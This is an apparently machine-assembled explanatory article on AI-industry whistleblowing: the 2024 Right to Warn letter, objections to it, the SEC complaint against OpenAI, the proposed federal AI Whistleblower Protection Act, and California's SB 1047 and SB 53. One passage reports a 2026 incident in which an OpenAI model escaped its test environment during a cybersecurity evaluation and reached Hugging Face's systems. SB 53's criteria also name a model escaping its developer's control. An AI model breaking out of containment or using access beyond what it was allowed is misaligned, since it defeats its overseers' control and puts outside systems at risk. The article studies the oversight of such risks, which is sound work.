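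Google's spokesman declined to comment to the *New York Times*, and Google DeepMind did not answer TIME. Anthropic did not immediately reply to the *Washington Post*, but one of its researchers, Amanda Askell, joined the argument on X and mentioned that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. By its own account, Anthropic had begun removing non-disparagement terms three days before the letter.

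No company appears to have adopted the four principles as written. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists several later changes, including OpenAI's decision to publish its internal policy on raising concerns, but does not mention any company adopting the principles. Companies changed most on non-disparagement, where Vox had already embarrassed OpenAI into acting, and much less on the letter's confidentiality demands.

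### Lawrence Lessig's help

Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, represented the signatories without pay. He founded Creative Commons, which promotes public access to copyrighted work, and had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents about the harm its platform did. Kokotajlo said on a podcast that Lessig offered his services after the Vox story, and that he then recommended Lessig to others who felt the same way. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he went from 10 clients to 15 within about a week in June.

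He was confident about his clients' equity. California law treats vested options as wages, he said, so a company cannot make people sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their options. He was much more guarded about confidentiality. His clients still worried that they would be liable if they spoke out, and he would not say how much of a risk Kokotajlo was taking. He hoped that OpenAI would free them voluntarily but was considering both a lawsuit and new legislation.

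Lessig also argued for the letter in public, writing an essay for CNN that urged companies to adopt its principles. He and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Lawfare, discussed how far a right to warn should extend in the podcast episode *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (2024). He compared such a right to fire alarms in schools. "Employees are an important line of safety defence," he said in Kevin Roose's *New York Times* report, which the NZ Herald carried.

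By November 2024 he was calling for more direct government regulation because he thought AI companies were ill-equipped to govern themselves (Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The following April he represented twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025). They accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots, a much broader complaint than the letter's.

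### The objections

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the most detailed case against the letter. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist, but thought this proposal was "arbitrarily broad and underdefined" and would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit.

He was right that Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern was broad. Almost any AI system could cause some harm, so almost any complaint about one could qualify. Saunders had anticipated this objection, saying that these were principles for companies and legislators to refine, and that it should still be possible to tell whether a company was broadly following them. That answer seems good enough for reports to a board or regulator, which can ignore trivial ones. It is weaker when an employee has gone to the press, because nobody can take the information back.

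Achiam also thought that some disclosures from the leading companies could be dangerous even if the employee meant well. He would have preferred a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. That right would have protected nearly everything the signatories had said so far, but it would not have helped Hilton's imagined employee, because the company's rushed testing would be confidential.

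Zvi took a position between the two. He did not think the proposal amounted to carte blanche, and he agreed that companies should at least not sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm. But he thought the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage, and that no company could credibly promise never to retaliate. He wanted companies to adopt the other three principles, and governments to set up a regulator that could receive secrets in confidence. If all this failed and the danger was great enough, he thought an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. This last resort is weak because it depends on people willing to be ruined, and a company can reduce their number by frightening its staff.

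Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. He wrote that their leaders had long let staff talk publicly about AI risk as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose the chance to fix problems early. Askell disagreed. She wrote that colleagues at Anthropic had sought her views on launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

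Her experience is encouraging but doesn't fully address Achiam's concern. It shows that colleagues will include someone who may object in a meeting, but he was worried about someone who may later talk to a reporter. Neither had evidence about how product teams would treat such a person, because no company had tried it.

There was some evidence about the red line, but only from one side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring, said in a podcast interview in June that he had written a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The official reason was a leak, which he said was a planning document with the sensitive parts removed. More than a week later, OpenAI had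 not publicly answered his account. If his account is accurate, an employee could get into serious trouble at OpenAI for telling the board about a risk, and Achiam was too generous in describing the company as having one red line.

Other critics thought the signatories said too little about actual harm. Platformer found the letter opaque and noted that the press coverage around it contained only one specific allegation. Kokotajlo had told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied this and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo also estimated a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, a figure many readers would have found hard to take seriously.

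A commentary from CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, criticized the signatories for concentrating on legal protection when they could have spoken out and, if necessary, lost their money. The criticism was a little unfair to Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up his equity, and to Saunders, who told TIME that his interview might cost him millions. It also overlooked the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI and could lose their jobs.

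The signatories said their confidentiality agreements kept them from giving more detail. Outsiders could not check this, and Kokotajlo weakened the explanation somewhat by saying on the podcast that the dangers of AGI were evident from public information. Still, public information is enough only for arguing about AGI in general, and it takes an insider to say whether a particular company skipped a particular test. Even someone who thinks human extinction is a fantasy might want to know that. Hilton hoped for support from researchers who study fairness and accountability as well as from those who worry about catastrophe.

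The signatories might have won over more of those researchers by saying more about earlier cases. They acknowledged previous whistleblowers only with the sentence "We are not the first to encounter or speak about these issues." Platformer named two of them, Haugen and the researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired from its AI ethics team. Haugen had shown the public Facebook's own documents, while the signatories were still asking for permission to describe what they had seen.

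## What regulators and the US Congress did

The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for promises because they thought the law gave them very little protection. Whistleblower lawyers and some members of Congress agreed. They first tried to use existing law against OpenAI, then tried to write a new law. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

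### Why existing law left AI staff exposed

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry at a time, often only after a disaster. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of the energy company Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, a law firm's argument for new legislation, also cites statutes on food safety, tax and money laundering.

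Each of these laws covers a particular kind of wrongdoing. One protects an accountant who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, that her employer has faked its profits, but probably none protects an AI researcher who tells the SEC that her employer's next model is dangerous.

Federal employees have broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It does not cover OpenAI employees. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A warning that a particular model can break into hospital networks could qualify, but a general fear that AI will end badly would not. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to be imminent for a disclosure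 to be protected.

State law fills little of the gap. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect employees only when they report legal violations, with New York the exception. Stephen Kohn argued in 2024 that judges in about 45 states could protect an employee with a valid fear of catastrophe. Even if he is right, the employee would learn whether she was protected only after losing her job and going to court.

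### An engineer with a lawful danger to report

In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

Suppose an engineer at another company believes a model due for release next month could do the same thing when customers use it. No federal law requires the company to hold the model back. If she tells her manager, the company can fire her, because she is employed at will. If she goes to the SEC, she is protected only if she reports a securities violation, such as the company telling investors about safety tests it never ran. She has no such violation to report if the company told investors nothing about safety.

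She could go to a member of Congress or another federal agency. Her concern fits the "substantial and specific danger" test well, but the 1989 act does not apply to her because she doesn't work for the government. If she tells a newspaper, the company can sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, so her safest choice is to say nothing.

### The complaint to the SEC

The *Washington Post* reported on 13 July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, using the one federal rule that seemed to cover the company's agreements with its staff. They had also written to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation of OpenAI's employment, severance, non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements.

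The whistleblowers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

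The exit release made an exception for government agencies, so the complaint about consent must have been about other documents or based on the view that this exception was inadequate. The complaint about rewards fits the release better.

The rule suited the whistleblowers because the SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. Imposing the agreement is itself the violation, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. OpenAI's main public defence, that it had never taken anyone's equity, would therefore have helped it much less with the SEC. The commission also brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

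No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. The commission does not usually confirm that it is investigating a company, so its silence is only weak evidence that it took no action. Even a successful case would have had limited reach, because the rule protects people who report securities violations. It would not have helped an engineer who wanted to report a dangerous model if the company had been honest with its investors about it.

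### Letters and a hearing

On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, whether it would stop penalising staff who raised concerns publicly, and whether it would let the government test its next model before release.

Jason Kwon replied on OpenAI's behalf that the company was committed to rigorous safety protocols. Altman wrote on X on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, and had voided the non-disparagement terms in May.

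His answer on computing power changed the promise. OpenAI had originally pledged the 20% to aligning superintelligence, but "safety efforts across the entire company" could also include work on products it was already selling. OpenAI could therefore keep the new promise while devoting very little computing power to superintelligence.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and well-known defender of whistleblowers in the Senate, wrote to Altman separately about the agreements and asked for the current versions. The following week Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, sent questions about how OpenAI handled whistleblowers and safety reviews. None of these letters had legal force, so OpenAI could answer as vaguely as it liked. Only a subpoena would have compelled it to produce documents.

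The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology heard from four former insiders on 17 September: Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Critics had said the letter lacked concrete claims, and Saunders gave the senators one. He said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He and Toner both asked Congress to protect whistleblowers.

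According to the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince lawmakers and people in the industry that they needed new legislation. The sponsors of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) include Schatz and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the September hearing, which supports this account. Grassley introduced the bill with them, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn on 15 May 2025. Senator Grassley's office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill was needed because restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going to the government.

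### What the bill would do

According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees of AI companies, as well as the companies' independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues read the original bill more narrowly and say a later version extended protection to contractors.

Under the bill, employees could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, such as the one Saunders described in his testimony about GPT-4. They could also report an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would need only a reasonable belief, even if it turned out to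 be wrong.

Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss under the AI whistleblower bill, according to Legisletter's plain-language summary, *S. 1792*. Schweller (2025), in *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*, also mentions regulators. Neither source lists journalists.

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffers retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay. She would first complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury decide it, according to *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The centre puts the time limit for a claim at three years or more, while The Legal 500 gives six. Both would be right if the bill follows Dodd-Frank, which sets one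 limit from the date of the retaliation and another from the date the employee learns the facts.

The bill would bar companies from using a confidentiality agreement against a protected whistleblower, making staff waive their rights under the bill, or forcing a retaliation claim into private arbitration. OpenAI's exit release had included a waiver of whistleblower claims and a clause sending disputes to an arbitrator.

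The danger test is the main change from existing law:

| Law | Who can use it | What they must be reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most federal civil servants | Illegality, waste, or a substantial and specific danger |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | People reporting on company finances | Fraud or securities violations |
| Most state laws | Private-sector employees | A violation of law |
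| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Staff and former staff of AI companies | A security lapse, a federal violation, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

The proposed test is also broader than the one in SB 53, California's AI safety law. Sayidali and colleagues say SB 53 protects a safety warning only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

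Under the bill, the engineer worried about next month's release could describe the danger to her manager and, if the company did nothing, to a Senate committee. The bill would protect her for reporting a failure to respond, which would be harder to establish if the company had replaced one risky feature and declared the matter closed. She would then have to show that a reasonable person could think this inadequate, though that is much easier than showing that the company broke a law.

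The bill would not protect employees who go to the press, so it leaves out the most controversial request in the Right to Warn letter. This is close to the compromise Zvi suggested in 2024, in which the government would receive companies' secrets in confidence. It also addresses much of Joshua Achiam's complaint about giving staff carte blanche to disclose confidential information.

But the bill would not give any official the power to stop the release. A committee could hold a hearing, and the Justice Department could investigate possible crimes. The engineer would keep her job, but the company could still release a dangerous model if doing so was lawful.

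### What its supporters would change

The most detailed criticism has come from people who want the bill to pass. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already has most of what such a law needs, but propose amendments to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Three of these four writers also argue for several changes at greater length in a separate article (Sayidali and colleagues).

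Sayidali and colleagues are most concerned about employees who never speak. The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable once someone has reported a danger and the company tries to punish her. A researcher still deciding whether to report may not know this, or may fear that the company would ruin her with legal costs before she won. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues would copy the SEC rule and make it an offence merely to impose such an agreement. OpenAI's experience supports their proposal, since its exit terms kept people quiet for years without the company having to go to court.

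The bill's treatment of equity is another weakness. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months loses $450,000 in salary, so double back pay would give her $900,000. Kokotajlo had put about $2 million in equity at risk. A court might count taking back equity as retaliation, or it might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. Sayidali and colleagues say one extra sentence in the bill would settle the question. That sentence would also have to cover exclusion from tender offers.

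Many of the people who find dangers in AI models work outside the companies. Companies invite outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack a model and report what goes wrong, and academics do similar work unpaid. A company that dislikes their findings can cut off their access. The bill would not help unpaid researchers, and Gitau and colleagues warn that it could leave out even evaluators under contract. Sayidali and colleagues contrast this with the SEC's programme, which has rewarded outsiders for years.

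Gitau and colleagues also found that the bill might not protect employees who report violations of state AI law. This matters because in 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier AI safety, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. To be protected, an employee who reported that her company had broken one of these state laws might have to show that the breach was also a substantial and specific danger.

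### Evidence from thirty earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to whistleblowers in other industries. It draws 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, the paper records 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the outcome, using interviews and press reports.

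At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation. In three more cases the evidence was unclear, so Beri and Baker give the share as 57–67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. This pattern supports the bill's decision to protect both internal and external reports, since an employee who starts with her manager may well end up talking to Congress.

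Money motivated only eight of the 30 whistleblowers, while at least 26 seemed to have moral reasons. Beri and Baker still recommend large financial rewards. They point out that only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample offers little evidence about the effect of rewards. They rely instead on economic theory, a review of experiments in which payment made people more likely to report, and the SEC's record. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. On an $18 million penalty, that would be $1.8 million to $5.4 million, enough to cover all or nearly all of a stake like Kokotajlo's.

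The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards, which looks like a serious omission given this evidence. But adding a reward based on a percentage of the penalty, such as 30%, would not help everyone the bill is meant to protect, because a company that releases a dangerous model lawfully pays no penalty. Beri and Baker designed their scheme to catch companies breaking AI regulations, so it would become much more useful once Congress had passed some.

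Beri and Baker also address the objection that rewards attract false tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker think bad tips do little harm if officials have enough staff to sort them from good ones. Critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 is far too small. Another worry is that payment might weaken people's moral reasons for coming forward, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

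The sample is least reliable on anonymity. Only four people sought it, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to become famous, so a list of famous whistleblowers is less likely to include them. Beri and Baker still recommend reporting anonymously, through a lawyer or a secure website. Anonymity may offer less protection at an AI company than at a bank with 50,000 employees. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, so a detailed complaint about the team's computing power would have had few possible authors.

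Beri and Baker's case for advice is stronger. They think whistleblowers were often under great stress and made poor decisions. A separate study of 26 people who reported drug companies found that half had stress-related health problems. Beri and Baker propose an official body that would tell a worried employee whether she has reasonable cause to report. The idea suits AI because an engineer may find it hard to know whether a model is dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

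All 30 people in the study came forward and got results, so the sample can't show how many others stayed silent, or whether a reward or a better law would have changed their minds. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by looking at colleagues who had known and kept quiet, but found little information. Their figures are best read as a description of the risks that well-known whistleblowers ran. They give good reason to expect retaliation at AI companies, but are much weaker evidence of how many more people a given policy would bring forward.

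### How the bill stalled in 2026

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill. A year later, Legisletter still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

In June 2026 the proposal's sponsors Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, so members often attach smaller measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

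That same month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-sponsored the whistleblower bill in the House, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft included its own whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would have needed approval from as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House science committee approved its parts in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. The package's three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models drew the most opposition.

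In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill in minutes unless a senator objects (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). Senators of both parties were blocking one another's bills that week. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so Grassley's attempt had failed too, but it did not report who had objected. Senators can also object privately before a request reaches the floor, so there may have been no public confrontation to report.

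*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked two AI safety bills from fast passage that month. Grassley's bill was probably not one of them, because two others fit the description. On 16 September, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner, which *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October.

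### The case against

Whoever stopped the whistleblower bill gave no public argument against it, so the opponents' reasons have to be inferred from the wider debate, where Paul gave the clearest ones. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported his view that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. He said an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead.

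His point about breadth also applies to some extent to the whistleblower bill, because "AI" covers much everyday software and a dismissed employee might present an ordinary dispute as a warning about danger. But the bill would not require anyone to build or redesign anything. It is also a good way to get the understanding Paul wants, because people inside the companies could tell Congress what they know.

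Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that the argument he hears against safety rules is competition with China. The whistleblower bill seems unlikely to slow an American company much, unless staff made so many reports that managers spent their time answering them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he could not see the bill as a giveaway to industry and that, at most, it "doesn't go far enough".

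President Trump preferred to leave safety to the companies. Earlier in September he had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and on September 29 he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had warned of lax supervision of model tests and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to Lau and colleagues. If that report is right, auditors would benefit from hearing from such employees, and the accord would be a poor substitute for protecting them, even if people who trust it see little need for employees to go to the government.

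### Where the bill stood in December

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the old package that dealt with the most powerful models, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

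The defence bill was still under negotiation at the end of November, and it was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. The current Congress ends on 3 January, when all unpassed bills lapse. If the protections have not become law by then, Grassley and Coons will have to reintroduce them.

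## State and European whistleblower laws for AI

California acted before Congress. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, three months before the resignations at OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which protects some AI staff who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. The federal bill would set a lower threshold for protection and apply nationwide. New York relied on its existing whistleblower law, and the European Union extended its own to cover breaches of its AI Act.

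### SB 1047 before and after the letter

SB 1047 was mainly about safety testing. It would have required companies to assess whether models that cost more than $100 million to train could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) included whistleblower protections before most people had heard of OpenAI's exit agreements. It forbade developers to stop staff from reporting violations to the state's Attorney General or to punish them for it. It also required an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for anyone who used it. But employees could report to the Attorney General only violations of the bill's own safety rules. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this kind of limit in June.

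Two weeks after their letter, the bill came before an Assembly committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs of the letter, which it misdates by two days. It also records a commitment by Wiener to expand the whistleblower protections. By the end of August, when both houses had passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), he had done so:

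| | April 2024 draft | Bill as passed in August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What staff could report to the state | Breaches of the bill's safety rules | Those breaches, and any AI model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Who could receive the report | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| Contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risks | Covered | Covered, along with subcontractors |
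| Contracts | General ban on preventing reports | Explicit ban on using terms of employment to prevent them |

The new protection applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Her explanation and the committee's analysis are good evidence that the events of May and June changed the text of the bill. Wiener had already included the anonymous channel and the cover for contractors, so those events don't explain these two provisions.

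### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. In its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it stressed its support for federal regulation. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in an open letter to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), saying they were "disappointed but not surprised" by their former employer's lobbying.

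They argued that federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers and that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation. They wrote that most of what SB 1047 required was already in voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, so the company was resisting only enforcement. They rejected the warning that developers would leave California, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. To show why voluntary commitments weren't enough, they cited the exit agreements, a security breach, and the early test of GPT-4 in India that Kokotajlo had described to the *New York Times*.

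Saunders and Kokotajlo praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they thought carefully balanced whistleblower protection with companies' intellectual property. They had asked companies for more in June, but were evidently willing to accept less in a bill that could pass.

Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have either prevented the Indian test or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful. According to the committee's analysis, the safety rules would apply only to models trained with about ten times as much computing power as the most advanced models at the time, so they would not have covered GPT-4. An employee could still have reported GPT-4 as a danger in itself, but only if she believed it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, which the committee's staff thought possible but unlikely. Skipping an internal review before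 showing a chatbot to a few thousand people is a breach of trust, but the bill did not clearly protect staff who reported it.

Far more insiders supported the bill than had signed the Right to Warn letter. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The companies objected mostly to the testing requirements and the cost of complying. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower protections, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers.

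Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". These objections did not concern the whistleblower protections, but a governor cannot veto only part of a policy bill, so the protections were lost too.

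### The report Newsom commissioned

Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of what California should do instead. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The study was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its section on whistleblowers begins by citing the Right to Warn letter. The draft's reviewers included Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the signatories, and Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member.

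Bommasani and Singer's team gave a more specific example of the signatories' legal point. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may clearly create a risk without breaking any law, so lawmakers might consider protecting a broader range of reports. The team was more cautious about who should be covered, because including contractors could make companies more accountable but might also require them to build extra reporting channels. It deliberately left out confidentiality agreements and enforcement, although these had caused much of the trouble at OpenAI.

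The panel's report set out the choice of whom to protect and endorsed no particular bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* therefore overstated the panel's position when it reported that the panel had recommended shielding all employees, contractors and third parties.

Wiener did not get the idea from the report either. By 27 March 2025, nine days after the report's draft appeared and almost three months before its final version, SB 53 already consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing centre. He had taken the protection for reporting dangers that break no law from SB 1047. The report probably helped him more with the governor. SB 53's opening findings cite it by name and repeat its description of whistleblower protections as "key instruments" for transparency.

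### How the Legislature narrowed SB 53

The spring version of SB 53 covered every employee of a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that company contracts often forbade nearly every disclosure the law did not explicitly protect. An employee might therefore be unable to take a safety concern even to the government. The committee had received no timely opposition to the bill.

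The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described protections for employees and contractors in one analysis of the bill. In a later analysis, written after changes to address opponents' concerns, it mentioned only employees. Then, between 2 and 5 September, amendments limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

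Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about bad publicity and losing trade secrets. He said that if too many people had the protection, more of them might use it unfairly. Joshua Achiam had made a similar objection to the Right to Warn letter in 2024, but it is weaker here because the bill protected reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing concerning. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved.

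The final law did, however, cover some smaller dangers. It applied to those threatening more than 50 people, while the spring version had set the threshold at more than 100.

### What SB 53 protects

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

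An employee in a safety role may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The wording resembles the test for US civil servants, but the last condition makes it much stricter. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

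- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

An employee covered by California's SB 53 may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a safety role who has the power to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't expressly protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

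Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff. The company has to send the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and share all reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This comes close to the internal process the Right to Warn signatories wanted, except that no regulator or independent expert automatically receives a copy. LawAI also found a gap, because an employee may use the channel in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. If the company identifies her, which LawAI thinks will often be possible, she could lose her job over a sincere but poorly supported report.

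SB 53 is strongest on contracts. It bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents safety staff from making a protected report, even if the developer never enforces the contract. Supporters of the federal bill want Congress to add a similar rule. But SB 53 might have allowed much of OpenAI's old exit release, because the law does not stop companies from banning public criticism.

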